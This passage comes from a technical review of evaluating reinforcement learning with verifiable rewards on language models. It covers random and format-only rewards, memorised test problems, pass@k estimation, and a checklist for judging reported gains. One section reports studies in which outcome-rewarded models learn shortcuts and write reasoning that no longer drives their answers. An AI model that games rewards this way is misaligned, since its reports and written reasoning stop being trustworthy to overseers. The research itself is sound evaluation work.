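With random rewards, 64 of the 78 additional correct answers came from problems on which the model switched from words to code. Where it used code both times, its accuracy fell slightly. With correct rewards, accuracy rose in every group, and the model solved more than half the problems in words. The groups contain different problems in the two runs, so the rows aren't exactly comparable, but the runs clearly changed the model in different ways.

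A control's result also applies only to the model, data and length of training it used. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than all the models' training data. The other rewards changed accuracy there by −0.4 to +4.5 points, while random rewards had raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points.

### Training on format and length alone

A team that wants to know what its shaping terms contribute can train on them without the task reward. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, did this with a point for a well-formed mathematical answer and a length reward that peaks at half the maximum length. With $x$ as the response's length divided by the maximum, the length reward is

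$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases}1-(1-2x)^2 & x\le 0.5\\ 1-2(2x-1)^2 & x>0.5\end{cases}$$

The length reward rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the length limit, then falls to −1 at the limit. A badly formatted response can't earn a positive total. Neither the length term nor the format term uses the correct answer.

The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another school competition. The last column is the gain from format and length divided by the gain from correct answers.

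| Starting model | Before | Correct answers | Format only | Format and length | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 123% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 78% |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 105% |
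| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 88% |

Xin and colleagues report higher percentages for the three models below 100%, such as 97% for the 72-billion-parameter model, because they divide final scores rather than gains. On that measure, the untrained 72-billion-parameter model would get 87%.

The 7-billion-parameter model's 3.8-point lead over training on correct answers is also less impressive than it looks, because each model answered each problem only once and two extra AIME answers account for 2.2 of those points. It is safer to conclude that training on format and length scored nearly as well as training on correct answers on these tests. Training on format alone came nearly as close on the Qwen models but was much further behind on the Llama and Mistral models.

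The timing fits the format experiments by Chang and colleagues. Accuracy rose almost identically with the format-only and correct-answer rewards for the first 15 steps, which accounted for about 85% of the improvement. Accuracy with the format-only reward then levelled off.

Clipping does not explain the gains from format and length rewards. The trainer made only one update per batch, so clipping should have had little or no effect, and a run with clipping switched off still averaged 55.0. Clipping could still explain the gains from random rewards, because those rewards lack the real signal that format and length provide.

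Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly activates knowledge the model already has. Their results support this for short runs on models with strong mathematical training, including OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra mathematical training. The results don't show that the gains from longer training on correct answers would stop at the same point.

### Memorised test problems

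Wu and colleagues propose that Qwen's gains from spurious rewards come mainly from test problems in its training data. To check, they gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set released after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

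This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen many of the test problems. To test whether memory also explains the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps and trained on 700 of each kind. Since the exact decimals are hard to hit, the correct reward gave partial credit. For an answer $a$ and a key $b$, it was

$$r = 1 - \tfrac12\min(|a-b|,\,1) - \tfrac12\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

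so an answer of 199 scores just under 0.5 when the key is 200.

With the correct reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave unstable results with little or no gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. On these problems, the model therefore learned something from the correct reward that it did not learn from random rewards.

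Wu and colleagues go too far in saying this rules out mathematical ability as the explanation for the MATH-500 gains. Besides being new, the problems are long calculations with no story or proof, and a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with them. Clipping could also strengthen both memorised answers and useful habits, since the model gives both a high probability.

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorised answers can't explain. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems as a different story, so its habit of using code seems to depend on familiar wording.

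Part of the gain may come from how the untrained model was prompted. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowers the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent improvement only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to what it scores without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that one irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training on random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the starting model when the starting model is given a few worked examples in its prompt. A team can check this before any of the control runs.

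### Evidence from inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026) looked for signs of memorization in a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained on wrong answers. They measured perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model. On MATH-500, the correct answers became more predictable during training, while the full text became less predictable. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. Yan and colleagues interpret Qwen's pattern as a shortcut from the question to a stored answer.

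They then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and checked how much of the accuracy gain returned. Copying the feed-forward parts, which are thought to store facts, restored more of the gain than copying the attention parts. The effect stayed strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Scaling selected neurons in this region made the contamination effect stronger or weaker.

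The study counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of its conclusion. The comparison with LiveMathBench is more convincing. Accuracy there rose only slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the reward was correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this small gain to better formatting and existing ability, so even their account allows for causes other than memory.

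### Conflicting replications

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both main explanations for the gains from random rewards, contamination and clipping. They report that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models, so contamination in Qwen2.5-Math can't be the whole cause of the gains. They also derive an upper limit on clipping's contribution to the training update. This limit shrinks with the learning rate, and they conclude that clipping gives no meaningful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the policy's outputs less varied and more confident, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate.

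According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Oertell and colleagues attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. Wu and colleagues reproduced the gain from random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the same kind of reward had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it.

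These reports disagree about both what happens on Llama and why. A team can't assume that random rewards are harmless noise on a model outside the Qwen family, so it has to run the control on its own model. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines as a routine diagnostic, along with tests on several model families.

### Choosing seeds and families

Suppose training with a correct reward beats training with a random one by 5 points, with three seeds each and a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds. The standard error of the difference is 2.4 points, so the lead is about twice its standard error. With so few runs, the estimate of the standard deviation is uncertain, so a conventional 95% test would require a lead of nearly 7 points. The team should report every seed's score, since an average can hide one run that collapsed.

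More test problems won't reduce this variation between seeds. Running more seeds also won't correct for a contaminated test set, because every run starts from a model that has memorised the same problems. The second model should come from a different family, with different training data, and at least one test set should be newer than both models.

A method that fails on a second model family may have failed because of its settings. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods, one that trains on a single example and one that rewards agreement with the majority answer. Both worked on Qwen models but often gave no gain on other models. However, they used the same training example for every model and did not search widely for better settings. Even within the Qwen family, their single-example run brought Qwen2.5-7B to only 54.8% on MATH-500, while the checkpoint released by the method's developers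 scored 71.2%.

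## Testing whether the model can do more

A control run can show that a gain came from rewarding correct answers, but not whether the trained model solves problems the starting model couldn't or just solves the same problems more often. To find that out, a team has to compare the two models directly on tasks that neither has trained on, and score only correctness, with no shaping terms.

### Matching the conditions

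Besides the same token limit and lenient scoring, both models need the same number of attempts at each problem. Each should also get the best prompt the team can find for it, chosen on a separate set of problems. Giving both models the training prompt would favor the trained model, which has had hundreds of steps to adapt to it. Suppose the trained model scores 60%, while the starting model scores 40% with the training prompt and 55% with a few worked examples. The better prompt alone closes 15 points of the 20-point gap, so training gained only 5 points beyond that.

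Published scores often come from tests run under different conditions. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) rescored several well-known models with the same verifier, prompt family and sampling budget, averaging over 32 responses per problem.

| Model | Benchmark | Reported | Rescored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 30.9% |
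| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| Polaris-7B | AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 43.1% | 38.5% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | Minerva | 48.0% | 39.3% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.3% | 85.7% |

The scores moved in both directions because the original reports used different prompts, dataset versions, sampling settings and numbers of samples. All the models in the table are already trained, so the table doesn't measure what any of them gained from training. But an error of 15.8 points in the score from before or after training would create or erase a gain of the same size.

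Tu and colleagues also draw on two critiques from 2025. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that several prominent gains shrank or disappeared when they used fixed settings and averaged over several seeds. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned recent claims because of incorrect baseline scores. Tu and colleagues say that the seed and sampling settings alone can move an AIME score by 3 to 5 points either way.

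The relevant error bar is for the difference between the models. For each problem, the team subtracts the starting model's success rate from the trained model's. The gain is the average of these differences, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of problems. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 2 percentage points on 400 problems and 7.3 on 30. More responses per problem make each difference less noisy, but they can't make up for having few problems.

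### When a model stops saying it doesn't know

Accuracy can also rise because a model declines fewer questions. Suppose a starting model answers 600 of 1,000 questions, gets 300 of them right, and says it doesn't know the answers to the other 400. The trained model answers all 1,000. It gets 300 right among the original 600 and 60 right among the other 400. Accuracy rises from 30% to 36%, but it is still 50% on the 600 questions both models answered, and the number of wrong answers rises from 300 to 640.

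Tu and colleagues found this pattern on factual questions. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model left 1,136 questions unanswered, and a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions both attempted, the Qwen2.5 model's accuracy was 12.5% and the reasoning model's was 10.0%. At 32 billion parameters, unanswered questions fell from 2,492 to 63, while accuracy on the questions both models attempted barely changed, from 17.4% to 17.1%.

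Reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause at these sizes. Versions of the models trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions already left just 102 and 76 questions unanswered. Fewer abstentions can also accompany a real improvement. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3, and its shared accuracy was higher, at 34.6% compared with 27.5%. A team should report the number of unanswered questions and the shared accuracy next to the headline score.

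### Estimating pass@k

Accuracy on one attempt measures how reliably a model solves problems. Pass@k measures which problems it can solve at all within $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The team doesn't know $p$, so it samples $n$ responses, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counts the correct ones, $c$. The standard estimator is

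$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ responses that contain no correct one. If one of four responses is correct and $k$ is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate is 0.5. Substituting the observed rate of 1/4 for $p$ in the first formula would give 0.44. Estimates made that way are too low on average, because the pass@k curve flattens as $p$ rises. The team computes the estimate for each problem and then averages across problems.

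When $k$ equals $n$, the estimator only records whether any response was correct. A pass@256 score from 256 samples therefore counts a problem solved once the same as one solved 200 times.

### How two curves cross

Suppose a test has two problems. The starting model solves the first with probability 0.20 and the second with probability 0.05. After training, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.

| Attempts (k) | Starting model | Trained model |
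|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The trained model does far better than the starting model with one attempt and far worse with 64, and their curves cross at six attempts. The trained model is the better choice for showing users a single answer, while the starting model is better for generating 64 programs and running tests to find one that works.

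A crossing doesn't prove that training removed a solution completely. If the trained model still solved the second problem 1% of the time, it would score 0.74 at 64 attempts, well behind the starting model, but 0.96 at 256. A problem with no correct response in 256 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, using a 95% confidence limit.

### The case that training narrows what a model can solve

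Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models with versions trained by RLVR, using the same prompt, temperature and limit of 16,384 tokens. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths set, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

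They also followed one GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 2,000 training problems and 821 unseen problems from the same source.

| Step | Training problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy on the training problems rose by 16.4 points, so a training curve would have looked healthy throughout. On unseen problems, accuracy rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4.

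Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' abilities are "bounded by the base model". Their lists of solved problems support this on AIME 2024, where a 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved only 19 of those 23 and no others. On a block of programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the starting model had solved, and solved one that the starting model had not.

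Yue and colleagues did not find narrowing with every algorithm. They compared six, including GRPO, whose scores match those at step 150 above. Three of the others had a pass@256 of 69.2% to 69.7% on the unseen problems, no lower than the starting model's 69.1%. Yue and colleagues also claim that the starting model already produces the trained model's reasoning paths, but this rests partly on a perplexity test of only two problems. They deliberately left worked examples out of the shared prompt, which may also have lowered the starting model's single-attempt scores.

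### Lucky guesses

A common objection to pass@k is that it rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the starting model had one for five of six (leaving out one unclear case), and the trained model for four of six. The curves also crossed on AIME after the removal of 12 problems that seemed easy to guess, and on programming problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test. Guessing therefore can't account for all the crossings.

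On some tasks, though, requiring the full solution instead of just the final answer can reverse which model scores higher. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to find the largest set of activities that don't overlap in time. The final answer is the number of activities, at most 16, so the starting model got nearly every answer right at least once in 256 attempts. The trained model scored slightly lower. But when they required the exact schedule, the starting model succeeded on 14% of problems and the trained model on about 64%.

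This is a large gain in what the model can produce within 256 attempts, and the usual answer-only score did not show it. Part of the gain may come from learning to list the activities in the required order. Wen, Liu and colleagues proposed a similar correction for maths, called CoT-pass@k, which counts a response only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. Tu and colleagues report that this measure often shows larger gains from RLVR than the answer-only version.

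### Longer training and problems newly solved

ProRL, which combined very long training runs with a KL penalty and reference resets, is the best-known counterexample to Yue and colleagues' conclusion. According to Tu and colleagues, ProRL reported solutions that sampling the starting model did not reach, with the largest gains where the starting model was weakest. Longer training alone is unlikely to explain this, because pass@256 fell as Yue and colleagues trained for longer. Yue and colleagues also found that adding a small KL penalty lowered pass@128, but they did not combine it with resets.

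*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling average can hide gains. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH problems and tracked every test problem that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it could solve before.

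Their explanation starts from the slope of the pass@k formula:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

At a success rate of 1/8, this slope is practically zero for $k$ = 256, because the model is already almost certain to succeed at least once. Training on a problem with one correct rollout out of eight therefore makes the model more reliable but adds little to pass@256. It also concentrates probability on fewer ways of answering, which can make rare solutions to other problems too unlikely to be sampled. This trade-off was worst late in training. Averaged over two harder benchmarks, accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

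Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems with no correct rollouts, by making the wrong responses less likely. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. This supports their account, but making wrong responses less likely also spreads probability over other responses, so part of the rise may come from greater variety rather than a new skill. A gentler version of the method left pass@256 within 0.4 points of the starting model's on three benchmarks and raised it by 10 points, or three problems, on AIME 2025. Each method had a single training run.

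Tracking individual problems also requires a test for noise. A problem with a true success rate of 0.3% looks solvable in about half of all 256-attempt evaluations, even if the model never changes. Chen and colleagues calculate how likely it is that all $c$ successes fall in the later of two such evaluations when the success rate hasn't changed:

$$P = \frac{\binom{256}{c}}{\binom{512}{c}}$$

One success gives a p-value of 0.50, which is very weak evidence. Five give 0.03 and seven give 0.007. A team that tracks hundreds of problems needs a stricter threshold than 0.05. Alternatively, it can give the starting model a second set of attempts and count how many problems the model "newly" solves without training.

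*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how training could make new problems solvable without teaching any new step. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts, too rarely for an ordinary test to detect. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 12% of the time. Whether greater reliability at steps the model already knew counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

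Evidence for narrowing has also continued to appear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses on problems that the starting model solves only occasionally, where repeated attempts help most. Its training method did better than ordinary RLVR mostly because the trained model stopped solving fewer of these problems. The experiments covered one model family and two maths benchmarks. The paper recommends reporting how many problems the starting model solved but the trained model didn't, which a single average can't show.

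Both sides find large gains on one attempt and frequent losses at high $k$. They disagree more about what to count than about the data. Counting the problems gained and lost separately would do more to resolve the disagreement than another comparison of averages.

### Tests that look past the final answer

A model can solve more problems without getting better at the reasoning it writes. Alam and Rastogi also trained their model to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. When they rewarded it only for getting the subsequence's length right, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and gave short answers. Its most common answer was correct more often than before, but the model did not get better at naming the subsequence itself.

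They suggest that the trained model had learned shortcuts, because simple features of each list predicted 74% of the variation in its answers but none in the starting model's. However, the features included intermediate results from a correct algorithm for the task, which weakens this evidence because they would also help predict the answers of a model that solved the problems properly.

The scheduling task gave better evidence of a gap between the written steps and the answer. Models trained on exact schedules usually began with a list meant to be sorted by finishing time, the first step of the standard method. Only about 2% of these lists were sorted correctly, even though the models produced the right schedule at least once for around 60% of problems. When the researchers rewarded only the sorting step, the model gave the sorted list as its answer and accuracy fell to almost zero. After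 30 updates on that reward, switching to a reward for correct answers no longer helped.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They cut the reasoning off after each token and measured the probability of the model's final answer at that point, $p_k$. With $p_T$ as the probability after all $T$ tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

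$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. If the model has settled on its answer before it starts to reason, every $p_k$ is close to $p_T$ and the score is near zero. A second measure, sufficiency, checks whether another language model reaches the same answer from the reasoning with and without seeing the question.

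Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17, and both rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. The researchers then trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. This worked better by about 5 points on average on tasks where both scores had ended low, while training with reasoning worked better by 18 points on the others. When both scores end low, a rise in accuracy means the model has become better at the task, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

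Yu and colleagues raised both measures by adding either one to the reward, while final accuracy stayed about the same. A shaping term can thus improve something that accuracy doesn't measure.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at 13 checkpoints of an RLVR run. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions to school maths problems and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's activations. Detection of the main type of error scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout the run, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another classifier could easily distinguish early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer, but hardly at all during the reasoning steps. They conclude that training changed how the model answers but not how it represents mistakes.

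Over the same checkpoints, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The pass@256 gain is only three of 128 problems, so it is weak evidence that the model can solve more problems. The first checkpoint also came after 200 steps of training, so any earlier change would not show up in the comparison. In one middle layer, detection already averaged 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement.

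*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), by contrast, identifies 13 internal features whose scores for involvement in reasoning were indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviour. But the features may have existed earlier and been too weak to detect, much as a model may be able to solve a problem even if it gave no correct responses in 256 attempts.

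### Telling the outcomes apart

For each problem, a comparison can show more reliable success, a newly reachable solution, no detectable change, or a loss. One run usually produces a mix of these results.

| Outcome | What to look for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable use of an existing ability | The starting model sometimes succeeds and the trained model succeeds more often | In Yue and colleagues' run, accuracy on unseen problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3% while pass@256 fell |
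| A newly reachable solution | The starting model fails in hundreds of attempts, including a fresh set, and the trained model succeeds several times with sound reasoning | Chen and colleagues' newly solved problems, ProRL's reported results, and the rise from 14% to 64% in exact schedules |
| No detectable change | The difference stays within its error bar at every k under matched conditions | The 32-billion-parameter models' accuracy on questions both answered, 17.4% and 17.1% |

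The strongest evidence is for training making a model use its existing abilities more reliably, because this result recurs across model families, algorithms and kinds of task. Training can also make new solutions reachable, but the clearest large gain comes from a narrow task on which the model was specifically trained. A small test set can easily hide a modest gain, so a team that finds no improvement should report the smallest difference its test could have detected.

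### A checklist for a reported gain

1. Does the curve plot the task reward alone? If not, how much of the rise came from each shaping term, and did any weight, filter, token limit or reference model change during the run?
2. Did an independent score, from a scorer that played no part in training or checkpoint selection, rise too?
3. Were the test problems absent from training, and are some of them newer than both models?
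4. Did the starting model get its best prompt, including one with worked examples?
5. Did both models get the same number of attempts, the same scorer and a token limit that cuts off few responses from either?
6. How much of the gain remains when the scorer accepts a correct answer anywhere in the response?
7. How many problems, responses per problem and training seeds are behind the figure, and how large is the error bar on the difference?
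8. How much of the gain appears with a random reward, or with the shaping terms alone, on the same starting model?
9. Did the trained model leave fewer questions unanswered, and did its accuracy improve on the questions both models answered?
10. What are the pass@k curves for both models, up to the largest number of attempts anyone would use?
11. How many problems did the trained model gain and how many did it lose, after allowing for sampling noise?
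12. Has a person read a sample of the correct responses, especially on problems that the model rarely solves?
13. Does the claim match the evidence? Higher accuracy on one attempt supports "more reliable", while "can solve new problems" needs the evidence in items 10 to 12.
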